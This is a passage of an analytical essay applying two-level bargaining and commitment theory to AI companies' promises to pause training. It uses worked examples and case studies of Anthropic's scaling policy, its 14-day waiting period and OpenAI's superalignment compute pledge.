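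The accident in the last row of the table is probably the more likely one. A deal is possible only if the two limits add up to at least 12 weeks. Either X's limit of 5 or Y's limit of 6 would have been safe on its own, but if both companies bind themselves at about the same time, the limits total only 11 and no deal is possible. The other side can try to prevent this by demanding that negotiators get enough authority to compromise from their own organisations before talks begin. The government in the example could refuse to start until each board had authorised its chief executive to accept at least 7 weeks.

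**Leverage when both sides fear a race.** X seldom knows Y's limit exactly, so binding itself always risks deadlock. X saves 1.5 weeks if the deal survives, but if the talks fail it loses the deal it would otherwise have had. Let L be the loss from deadlock, measured in weeks of delay, and q the chance that binding causes deadlock. Binding is worthwhile only if 1.5(1 − q) is greater than qL. When L is 6, X can accept up to a 20 percent chance of deadlock. When X fears that an unrestrained race could end in disaster, L might be 30, and X can accept only about a 5 percent chance.

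Fear of a race also makes the limit less convincing. If X's insiders would rather wait eight weeks than race, Y may expect the board to repeal its five-week resolution as soon as the talks fail. X could adopt a limit it cannot lift, but then it could not back down if it had misjudged Y. When only Y fears the race, X is in a stronger position, because Y will concede a lot and X loses little if the talks fail. If both companies fear a race, they should care more about getting a deal that works than about who waits an extra week.

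### A deal that will pass, and a slightly worse one that won't

X can also gain from what Y believes about X's insiders. Putnam advises negotiators to convince the other side that their own win-set is "kinky", meaning that their insiders are certain to approve the proposed deal but would probably reject one slightly better for the other side.

Suppose X offers to wait 5 weeks, leaving 7 for Y, and Y values any deal at 9 minus the weeks it has to wait. The offer is worth 2 to Y, and a deal in which X waited 6 weeks would be worth 3. If Y thinks X's insiders have a 95 percent chance of approving 5 weeks and an 85 percent chance of approving 6, it should hold out for 6, which is worth 2.55 on average, compared with 1.9 for accepting 5. If X persuades Y that 5 weeks is certain to pass and that 6 has only a 30 percent chance, Y should accept, because accepting is worth 2 and holding out is worth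 0.9 on average.

X needs Y to believe both parts. If X complains too much about its investors, Y may doubt that they would approve even 5 weeks, and ask for something extra to cover the risk. Putnam points out that Y has a reason to pretend to doubt this even if it doesn't.

Jimmy Carter managed this balance in 1978. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, wanted the United States to lift its controls on domestic oil prices. Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn before the summit, then talked privately with Schmidt about his political problems. Schmidt came to believe that Carter could not lift the controls at once but could by 1981. An AI developer might similarly let the other side meet a sceptical director or a large investor, whose objections would be harder to dismiss in person than when described by a chief executive.

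A negotiator's claim that insiders will accept no more is easier to believe at an obvious stopping point. An equal split of six weeks each is easy to defend to staff at both companies, so either chief executive could plausibly say that insiders would accept six weeks but not seven. A negotiator can also put a draft to a real vote and let insiders reject it. A chief executive whose board rejected a seven-week draft would have good evidence to show the rival, but might also face a more hostile board.

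Hiding one's real limits does the most harm when a deal could trade a halt in releases against a halt in training. If the chief executive claims both are equally impossible, the other side cannot find the combination that everyone would accept. Putnam says negotiators need fairly accurate information about each other's insiders to find such packages.

### Making a promise believable

A rival deciding whether to join a pause mostly wants to know whether the other company will keep its side. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to show that they mean what they say. A leader who ties their hands will be worse off only if they fail to follow through, for example because voters punish them for breaking a public commitment. A leader who sinks costs spends money at the start, for example by mobilising troops, and can't recover it whatever happens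 next.

A company that sinks costs shows what it already wants, while one that ties its hands changes what it will want to do later. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying this difference between signalling and commitment, which earlier scholars had often confused.

To see the difference, suppose X could gain $200 million by restarting early while Y is still waiting. X might first spend $300 million on a safety laboratory that it would not otherwise have built. A company planning to cheat would not spend $300 million to gain $200 million, so Y can infer that X probably values the shared pause for its own sake. But once the laboratory is built, X has spent that money whether or not it restarts early, so the laboratory would not discourage X from restarting if a new opportunity made that worth $250 million.

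If X instead deposits $300 million that it will forfeit by restarting early, the loss still outweighs the $250 million gain. The deposit also costs X almost nothing if it keeps its promise. But if Y cheated, or if X urgently needed a new model to defend against an attack, X would have to forfeit the money or continue a pause that no longer made sense.

Fearon's model of international crises contains a similar trade-off. In equilibrium, leaders don't bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, but this carries a greater risk of war because a leader who has made retreat damaging may be unable to avoid a fight.

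Real measures often mix sunk costs with hand-tying. Anthropic moved more than 100 staff to safety work in November 2026, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The time those people would have spent on new models is a sunk cost. But the company can move them back, so the transfer does little to tie its hands.

**Why future promises are harder.** *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It identifies two difficulties, and both also apply to companies.

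They call one of them the power shift problem. A penalty must outweigh what the promiser would gain by breaking the promise at the time, and powerful AI could make that gain enormous, so a sum that looks large now might later be too small. A $300 million deposit may hold X to a six-week pause this winter, but it would not stop X from pursuing a model that could do the work of its whole research staff if X expected that model to earn $20 billion.

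The other difficulty is the type shift problem. In standard models, the promiser's aims stay the same, but in practice new people take over and existing leaders change their minds. Patell and Guest add that other countries may expect American intentions to become more aggressive as the United States nears dominance. At a company, the founder who made a pledge might sell the company or lose a dispute with the board. A rival therefore has to judge the company's future leaders as well as its present ones.

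A public promise ties a leader's hands only if somebody will punish them for breaking it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Shareholders have a similar reason not to punish a company that breaks a promise to its rivals, since the company may become more valuable. Staff and customers who chose the company for its safety record are more likely to object. A pledge to pause is therefore probably more believable from a company that has many such staff and customers and would find them hard to replace.

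Patell and Guest are less pessimistic about cases where other countries are uncertain about American capabilities and intentions. The signal then only has to raise their confidence enough to keep them from attacking. Similarly, a rival doesn't need to be certain that X will keep its word. If joining the pause is worthwhile whenever X is at least 70 percent likely to comply, a modest deposit that raises the rival's estimate from 60 to 75 percent is enough.

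### How often tying hands has worked

In the concluding chapter of *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), Peter Evans found that leaders in the book's case studies seldom tied their own hands on purpose, and seldom got better terms when they tried. One possible reason is that leaders do not know in advance which concessions they will need to make. In the 12-week example, a limit of 5 weeks helps X, but it would prevent a deal if Y's insiders turned out to accept only 6.

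*In View of Ratification* (Hug and König 2002), a later study of the negotiations over the European Union's Amsterdam Treaty, found more support for Schelling's argument. Governments that faced tougher ratification at home did better at keeping unwelcome items out of the treaty. But these governments had mostly inherited their constraints, so the result doesn't show that a leader would gain by creating one.

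The evidence on what makes promises believable comes largely from military alliances. Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, asked whether a nuclear power can protect an ally by publicly promising to defend it, which ties its hands, or must also station nuclear weapons on the ally's territory, which sinks costs. Using data on foreign deployments from 1950 to 2000, they found that formal alliances with nuclear states seemed to deter attacks, and that stationing weapons there did not add to the effect. This suggests that a public commitment can be effective without an expensive gesture. However, a state that breaks an alliance risks its reputation with every other ally, and an AI company may have fewer such relationships to lose.

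In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) describes how Schelling's idea became an answer to a central problem of American foreign policy after 1945: how to make threats to fight for distant interests believable. Reiter argues that states often avoid tying their hands because they don't want their commitments to drag them into the wrong war. A developer has a similar reason to hesitate, since a binding pledge could hold it to a pause that its rivals had abandoned.

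None of these studies is about companies, but they suggest that a developer can expect to gain little from inventing limits to get a shorter pause, and somewhat more from a commitment that would penalize it for breaking its promise.

### What a developer could bind itself with

How tightly a device binds a company depends on who can remove it and what they would lose by doing so.

| Device | Who can undo it | What undoing it costs |
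|---|---|---|
| Conditional pledge | The company, by deciding that rivals have not met the condition | Little, unless an outsider judges the condition |
| Charter clause | Directors and shareholders together | Time and a public vote |
| Published safety framework | The company | Criticism, and perhaps resignations |
| Law that penalises breaking the framework | The legislature that passed it, or Congress | A political campaign |
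| Embedded outside evaluators | The company, unless a law requires them | Suspicion about why they left |

Conditional pledges protect a company from waiting while others train, and they can also support a longer pause. The invented company's investors would accept a pause of 8 weeks if rivals matched it, but only 4 weeks if they didn't. Its chief executive could therefore promise 8 weeks on the condition that rivals do the same, without exceeding what investors would accept.

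When a pledge depends on what rivals do, someone has to decide whether they have met the condition. In its charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. OpenAI would judge both the odds and whether the rival's values qualified, so it could avoid the obligation without openly breaking it. A pledge that names the rivals, sets a date and leaves the decision to an outside evaluator would be much harder to escape.

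Two conditional pledges can also fail to produce a pause. If each developer will stop training only after the other does, both keep training. They can avoid this by agreeing to stop on the same day, once an evaluator confirms that both are ready.

**Charter clauses.** A company's legal charter is harder to change than a policy. (OpenAI's 2018 charter is not a charter in this sense.) In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the directors must normally propose an amendment and holders of a majority of the votes must approve it. A charter could require the company to pause when its models reach some level of danger, and could require a two-thirds vote or a trust's consent to remove that clause.

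Such a clause would do little to bind a founder who controls both the board and the votes. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg could add a pause clause one year and remove it the next, though doing so would cause him some embarrassment. The conditions that OpenAI accepted from the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025 are probably sturdier, because shareholders can't vote them away. But the harder a clause is to remove, the more important it is to choose the right trigger. A charter that required a pause at a certain test score could become useless, or harmful, once models had mastered the test for reasons unrelated to danger.

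Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they will test for dangerous capabilities and when they will hold a model back. Staff and critics can quote a framework when the company falls short of it. But the company can rewrite its framework, and some developers have already weakened theirs.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes, based on the revenue it reported for the third quarter of 2026. The publicity of a court case would probably hurt a developer more than the fine. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers, which makes violations more likely to come out.

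SB 53 lets a developer change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A company that wants to escape a promise to pause can therefore delete the promise publicly and avoid the penalty for breaking it. The law thus constrains secret violations much more than open retreat, though an open retreat does at least warn rivals, who could then stop waiting too.

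The company cannot repeal SB 53 by itself, but the state legislature could, and Congress could override it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes a continuing debate in Washington about federal preemption, a national law that would stop states from making their own rules. Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states can exceed. He also argues that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from lawsuits when it fails to take reasonable care. A chief executive who lobbies for these positions helps keep limits on their own company as well as on its rivals. But lobbying requires a smaller sacrifice than a pause, so it is weaker evidence of what the company would give up.

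In September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators employee-like access, and it has begun working with them. Amodei wrote that they would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. He called this the key step for making any promise about pace verifiable.

Evaluators make it more likely that others will find out if a company restarts early, though they don't prevent it from doing so. Suppose X would gain $200 million from a secret restart but lose $500 million in staff and customers if exposed. If the chance of exposure is 30 percent, the expected loss is $150 million, so X profits by cheating. If evaluators inside the company raise the chance to 80 percent, the expected loss rises to $400 million, which is more than the gain. Evaluators therefore strengthen every other device in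 the table, but they add little if nobody would punish the company after they reported it.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike a bank, which is legally required to keep its supervisors, Anthropic could end its evaluators' access, even though Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, described it as permanent. Doing so would look bad, especially if the evaluators had the right to announce it and say why. Amodei has called on governments to require other frontier companies to match the commitment, and such a law could also prevent Anthropic from ending the access.

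### Anthropic's 14-day experiment

The measures Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026, along with the delay to its next model, did little to bind the company. Amodei described them as first steps towards voluntarily following the legislation he was proposing, "steps which we hope to formalize over time". He called one of them an experiment. Under that measure, for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable.

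The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Amodei suggested a law that would set the wait at 60 to 90 days at first and let a qualified agency lengthen it. Such a law would tie the company's hands, because Anthropic could not shorten the wait by itself. The voluntary version has no announced penalty, and Anthropic can presumably end the experiment at any time.

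Companies have respectable reasons to start this way. Nobody has much experience running such a rule, which requires deciding which models advance the frontier and which research counts as improving capabilities. A company that wrote its first attempt into its charter might be stuck with bad definitions. Competition is another reason. Amodei argues that Anthropic can do more to move other companies towards safer practices when it leads the industry. By that reasoning, a pledge that left it far behind would reduce its influence as well as its revenue.

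Critics have attacked both the length of the wait and the argument for staying ahead. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if six more generations of models come between the start of rapid self-improvement and a loss of control, waiting 14 days for each would gain only 84 days. He objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer waits without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

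Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questions whether Anthropic needs to lead. He argues that when Anthropic races to build superintelligence to set an example on safety, it encourages others to race too. Amodei accepts that a company can set an example from second place, though he thinks the effect is weaker.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, views the experiment more favourably. His group's model predicts that the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He also sees value in practising the technique. But the forecast assumes that the company keeps the rule throughout the period of rapid progress, when the temptation to drop it would be greatest. If Anthropic ended the experiment after one or two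 models, most of the predicted delay would disappear.

Häggström is asking a lot when he demands an unconditional wait from a company whose insiders may tolerate a long delay only if rivals share it. Anthropic is less constrained than most, however, because its founders have unusual voting power and it has enough cash to get through a long pause. It could also bind itself more tightly without going as far as he wants. For example, it could promise to give rivals 60 days' notice before ending the 14-day wait, or to extend the wait to 60 days once OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed to do the same and let evaluators check. If they refused, Anthropic would have given up almost nothing by promising the extension, and if they accepted, all three companies would wait longer without Congress having to act first.

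## Promises that fail because insiders refuse them

A penalty can give a chief executive a reason to keep a promise but not the power to keep it. Suppose a company has deposited $300 million that it will forfeit if it restarts training before an eight-week pause ends. The chief executive intends to wait. In the fifth week, the directors decide they would rather lose the deposit than lose more customers, so they replace the chief executive and restart training.

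Involuntary defection is Putnam's term for failing to keep a promise because insiders refused to ratify it. Voluntary defection is breaking a promise one could have kept, usually because cheating benefits the one who cheats. Most theories of cooperation deal only with voluntary defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each of the two players does better by cheating, no matter what the other does, and neither has insiders who could stop them from cooperating.

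Putnam's examples come from trade. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a rule under which customs officers based the duty on some imported chemicals on the price of similar American products. If an imported chemical cost $100 and the American version sold for $150, a 20 percent duty came to $30 instead of $20. Congress never approved the change, so the American government could not deliver it. A few years later, the Japanese prime minister, Eisaku Satō, promised President Nixon that Japan would limit its textile exports. Japanese textile makers and their allies in government resisted, Satō could not keep his promise, and the dispute lasted until 1971.

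Cheating and failed ratification need different remedies. Negotiators who expect to deal with each other for years have less reason to cheat, but that expectation doesn't help them win votes in Congress. At the Bonn summit of 1978, the Germans and Japanese carried out their side of the bargain more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices, and the agreement didn't protect them if he cheated. They had worried much less about cheating than about whether he could get the change past American politicians. Carter told reporters afterwards that each leader had been "careful not to promise more than he can deliver".

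Fear that a deal won't be ratified can be enough to prevent it. Between 1985 and 1987, German officials doubted that the Reagan administration could cut the American budget deficit, even if the president sincerely promised to. Putnam calls this doubt a key obstacle to economic coordination. Similarly, the head of an AI company might trust a rival's chief executive and still refuse to join a pause, for fear that insiders at the rival company would reject it.

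The label also depends on who made the promise. In the deposit example, the chief executive defected involuntarily, but the directors could have kept the company's word and chose not to, so a rival that regards the promise as the company's will feel cheated.

### Why leaders promise what insiders may refuse

Involuntary defection happens only when a leader is unsure what insiders will accept. Even a sensible, well-informed leader may knowingly risk their refusal.

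Suppose a chief executive knows only that the longest pause investors will accept is between 4 and 10 weeks, with every length equally likely. A government offers the company benefits worth 1 for each week of a pause that goes ahead, and nothing if investors block it. A 4-week pledge is certain to pass, so it is worth 4. A 5-week pledge has a five-in-six chance of passing, so it is worth 5 × 5/6, or about 4.2, on average. No other length has a higher average, so 5 weeks is the chief executive's best choice even though one such pledge in six will fail.

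If the chief executive also loses 3 when a pledge fails, perhaps in reputation, the 5-week pledge is worth only about 3.7 on average, and the safe 4-week pledge becomes the better choice. Punishing failure can therefore make leaders more careful about what they promise, even when they never intended to cheat.

Iida's 1993 model linked failed ratification to incomplete information at home. A 1996 sequel focused on these failures. It assumed that negotiators must satisfy insiders whose preferences are uncertain, rather than making the usual assumption that each side is a single actor. This uncertainty was crucial to explaining why ratification fails. Institutions also affected the bargain by changing how much insiders revealed.

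In the 1996 model, polling insiders before the talks or reopening the talks after a refusal can make matters worse, even though both seem like sensible precautions. Either can lead insiders to vote strategically, like the investors in the earlier example who held out for a shorter pause. The model also predicts relatively even terms when both sides have insiders to satisfy, as two rival developers usually do.

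Some leaders take a larger risk by trying to bypass the people they answer to, and Roesch describes involuntary defection as the result when they fail. If a chief executive announced a pause without telling the board and the board then refused it, the defection would still be involuntary, but the chief executive would deserve much more blame than one whose investors had unexpectedly changed their minds.

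### What the risk does to a rival's decision

Suppose company X has promised a pause and company Y is deciding whether to match it. If Y matches the pause, it gains 6 if X keeps the promise and loses 4 if X breaks it. If p is the chance that X keeps the promise, Y's average gain from matching is 6p − 4(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is greater than 0.4.

Now suppose that X's chief executive is entirely honest but needs the consent of staff, board, investors and a computing partner, each of which is 80 percent likely to accept. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all four accept is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, which is barely high enough for Y to join. If a fifth group, such as a parent company, must also agree, the chance falls to about 0.33 and Y should refuse. Y would then reject an honest partner even though each group inside X probably supports the pause.

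A small risk of cheating has a similar effect. If Y thinks there is a 10 percent chance that X's chief executive will break the promise even with all four groups in favour, the chance of delivery drops from 0.41 to about 0.37.

Independence is a strong assumption, because the groups watch the same events and each other. A frightening accident could win over all of them, and a rival's impressive new model could turn them all against the pause. Suppose conditions are favourable three times out of four, and each group is then 95 percent likely to accept. The rest of the time, each is only 35 percent likely to accept. Each group is still 80 percent likely to accept overall, but the chance that all four accept is now about 61 percent, and adding a fifth group lowers it only to 58 percent.

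The groups' interests can also conflict. If the terms that please staff annoy investors, the groups will tend to refuse on different occasions, and the pledge will fail more often. With four groups that each accept 80 percent of the time, the chance of delivery could be as low as 20 percent if their refusals never overlap, or as high as 80 percent if they always refuse together. Y therefore needs to know what would make X's insiders refuse, as well as how likely each group is to refuse.

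X can improve the odds by getting some approvals before it makes the promise. If the board and the computing partner have already signed, only the approval of staff and investors remains uncertain, and the chance of delivery rises to 0.64 if their decisions are independent.

Y can also reduce what it stands to lose. If outside evaluators would report a restart within days, Y might lose only 1 instead of 4 from a broken promise, and it should then join whenever X has more than a one-in-seven chance of delivering. Quick detection helps whether X's chief executive cheats or is overruled by the board, so Y does not have to work out beforehand which danger is greater.

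### Telling cheating from failed ratification

After a promise to pause training fails, outsiders usually know that training has resumed but not what the chief executive told the board beforehand. The chief executive may also give up on keeping the promise without asking anyone, because they expect a refusal. There would then be no vote or petition to show that insiders stood in the way, just as there would be none if the chief executive had simply preferred to restart.

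Putnam warns that a negotiator may disguise a voluntary defection as an involuntary one. For example, a chief executive who no longer wants to keep a promise to pause training could tell staff how much the pause will reduce the value of their shares, wait for them to petition against it, and then announce with regret that the company must drop the pause to keep its best people. The company could then go ahead with its training run without the chief executive losing a reputation for honesty.

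However, a leader who says that insiders overruled them admits that they could not keep their promise, so rivals will discount the next one. Faking an internal refusal therefore makes most sense for a leader who expects no more deals, or who can soon say that the obstacle has gone.

Putnam expects concern for reputation to discourage faking, but he leaves open how much a negotiator's reputation affects the group's, or the group's affects the negotiator's. If an AI company replaced a chief executive who had broken a pledge, rivals would have to decide whether to trust the successor more.

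The most visible sign of a refusal is a staff revolt. How much should it change a rival's opinion? Suppose that 30 percent of broken pledges are involuntary, and that a revolt accompanies 80 percent of those and 20 percent of the voluntary ones. Out of 100 broken pledges, the numbers would be:

| | Revolt | No revolt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Voluntary | 14 | 56 | 70 |

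A revolt occurs in 38 cases, and in 24 of those the failure is involuntary. Seeing a revolt therefore raises the chance that the failure was involuntary from 30 percent to about 63 percent, while seeing none lowers it to about 10 percent. These percentages are invented, and 10 percent would be too low where the refusal might come from investors or a computing partner, who could refuse entirely in private.

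### Whether to punish or forgive the company

Suppose a rival gains 3 by continuing to cooperate with an honest leader whose insiders refused, and loses 4 by continuing with one that cheated. After a revolt, the rival gains about 0.4 on average by continuing, which is slightly better than breaking off. Without a revolt, it loses about 3.3 on average by continuing.

Forgiving every company that has a revolt would soon encourage companies to fake them. If cheats learned to provoke revolts in 60 percent of cases instead of 20, 42 voluntary failures would come with a revolt, alongside the 24 involuntary ones. The chance that a failure with a revolt was involuntary would then be only 36 percent, and forgiving would leave the rival worse off by about 1.5 on average.

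Forgiving a leader is also different from relying on them again. Investors who refused an eight-week pause in March will probably refuse another in June, however honest the chief executive is. The rival could ask for a shorter pause, or for the investors' approval before the new pause begins. If the chief executive had cheated instead, the investors' approval would do little good, and the rival would need closer inspection or a larger deposit.

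Some punishment for honest failure is still useful because it gives leaders a reason to find out what their insiders will accept before promising anything. Too much punishment would stop them from promising at all. It seems reasonable to be more lenient with a chief executive who got the board's approval and then lost it than with one who never asked, since only the second could easily have avoided the failure.

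### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to that.

According to Kahn's sources, the team got much less compute than that, through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but executives routinely rejected the team's requests. Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, wrote after resigning in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation published in 2026, reports that the team's share was about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

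The wording left OpenAI a lot of room. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. OpenAI disbanded the team after about ten months. At 5 percent a year, the team should have received about 4 percent by then, so 1 to 2 percent would have been too little. The comparison is rough, because the New Yorker's figure may be a share of a larger total than the one OpenAI had in July 2023. But 1 to 2 percent would fit the promise only under a plan that left most of the computing power until the end.

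Senior executives refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team that its requests had failed, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Kahn's sources did not describe a refusal by investors, Microsoft or the engineers who would have had to give up the chips. In Putnam's broad sense of ratification, OpenAI had to ratify its announcement through the quarterly budget, and the managers in charge of the budget did not ratify it.

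The failure could have been involuntary if Altman wanted to keep the promise and his deputies stopped him. But a chief executive can normally overrule a vice president, and nothing in Kahn's account suggests that Altman tried. When Leike resigned, Altman and Brockman thanked him and wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. They then described an approach that put more weight on testing models already in development than on theories about controlling future ones. This sounds more like a change of priorities than a complaint about colleagues who had blocked a promise.

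The staff revolt of November 2023 concerned Altman's firing, so it should not count as the kind of revolt in the table, but it may still have affected the promise. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power grew worse afterwards. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the one person influential enough to argue successfully for its share. This fits Roesch's view that agreements break down when internal support changes. However, another source said the problems had existed from the start, in which case the company may never have meant to give the team as much as it promised. The later resignations don't suggest that staff blocked the promise either, because Leike was protesting the company's lack of support for his team's work.

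Competition explains the outcome at least as well. Chips that the team used could not serve customers or train the next product, and Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But commercial pressure could have changed Altman's mind or strengthened the executives who disagreed with him, so it does not show whether the defection was voluntary or involuntary.

The failure was probably voluntary, because the refusals came from the company's own management and there is no sign that its chief executive fought them. But the evidence is one-sided, since the sources were anonymous, most supported the team's version of events, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. For Sutskever and Leike, who were counting on the computing power and could not make the company provide it, the failure was involuntary.

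### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which linked its models' capabilities to the safeguards they would need. If the models improved faster than the safeguards, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

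The commitment had always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, provided Anthropic also pressed the American government to act. The wider exception appeared in a footnote, and many people outside the company thought the promise was unconditional.

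Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delay development in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is under control, and it would delay its own work until it had matched their safety measures.

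Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which may be the most likely situation. In version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic added a softer statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when the policy did not require it. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the latest on 2 December. So the company has dropped its general promise to pause, kept a narrower promise that depends on its competitors, and added a statement of intent.

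No group inside Anthropic is known to have rejected a pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that he had pushed for the change for about a year and led the work on the new version. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the company followed the same procedure in February, the people with formal power over the promise agreed to weaken it.

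Insiders also had no pause to refuse. Anthropic said it worried that a careful developer might stop while careless ones carried on, and it wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". The company changed its promise before it came due, whereas Congress rejected a change that American negotiators had already agreed to.

Insiders can also resist a promise by making sure its conditions are never met. Karnofsky wrote that declaring a model to have crossed one of the higher danger thresholds could have been "extremely damaging to the company", because Anthropic's old policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgments as a result. If such pressure did change a finding, outsiders would not see a refusal, because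 the company would appear to be following its policy.

**Whether the leadership tried to deliver.** Anthropic did carry out some earlier parts of the policy. It promised strong protection against jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its restrictions) for requests that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Researchers had to build filters, engineers had to run them cheaply, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have achieved this protection without something like the policy. The case also shows that a published promise can get departments with other priorities to cooperate, at least when the goal is achievable.

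The higher levels of the policy were much harder to meet. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the company's models from state-backed attackers in the time available, except by pausing, possibly for years, or restricting its work so severely that the effect would be similar. Anthropic (2026) cited a RAND report that described the strongest level of security as "currently not possible". Putnam's two kinds of defection don't cover this problem, because a company can't deliver something that nobody knows how to build, even if everyone inside it supports the promise.

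Anthropic could still have paused. Karnofsky opposed pausing alone on the merits, and did not say that staff or investors had ruled it out. He argued that evidence about the danger would remain ambiguous for a long time, so others would probably see a lone pause as crying wolf. He also thought some companies close behind would treat it as an opportunity.

Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as reasons for loosening its commitment to pause, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A model that treats the company as a single player predicts the same decision, since pausing alone becomes less attractive as rivals catch up.

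One could extend the two-level account by supposing that Anthropic's leaders expected insiders to refuse a long pause and removed the promise before it was tested. Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. But he did not say who would prevent a slowdown, and his argument works just as well if the leaders themselves would decide against one.

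Critics think Anthropic broke its word when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one person wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky accepted that there was probably some truth in such claims but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who followed the matter closely regarded the revision as a broken commitment.

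Williams and Freund were also concerned at first, but came to prefer an openly weaker policy to a promise that the company would not keep. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Their argument is a good reason for Anthropic to have revised the policy openly, but it doesn't resolve the objections of people who had relied on what employees told them earlier.

There is too little evidence to call the revision an involuntary defection. Whether it was a voluntary one depends on what Anthropic had promised. People who relied on the written policy had been told that Anthropic could change it and that competition might excuse the company from pausing, but those who relied on employees' assurances had reason to expect more. Both kinds of promise seem to have existed, so the case is best left unclassified.

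Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model by at least six weeks makes it less likely that insiders would have blocked every pause. But it is little evidence of whether they would have accepted a pause lasting years, which Karnofsky thought the old policy might require. The delay also did not restore all the trust the company had lost. Nolan reported that it came amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates whom Anthropic had once considered its closest allies.

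## How outside pressure and side deals change what insiders accept

A chief executive who expects insiders to refuse a pledge can shorten it or try to change what they will accept. Rivals and governments can help change what insiders will accept, sometimes on purpose. Putnam built his theory around a summit at which three governments helped one another change what insiders at home would accept.

### The Bonn summit of 1978

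In the mid-1970s Western economies were recovering slowly from the first oil shock. The Carter administration and many economists wanted the United States, Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies together and pull the others along, like locomotives. The Germans and Japanese objected that careful managers should not have to bail out spendthrifts. They also complained that Americans imported too much oil and seemed not to care about the falling dollar. Price controls kept American oil cheap, and Carter's energy programme was stuck in Congress.

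At Bonn, each of the three leaders promised something the others wanted. According to Putnam, each promise already had supporters inside the government that made it, but those supporters had been losing the argument.

| Country | Promise | Insiders in favour | Insiders against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Extra fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of national product | Chancellor's Office, Economics Ministry, Social Democrats, unions | Finance Ministry, Free Democrats, business, banks and the central bank |
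| Japan | New efforts to reach 7 percent growth | Trade ministry, Economic Planning Agency, business groups, some governing-party politicians | Finance Ministry |
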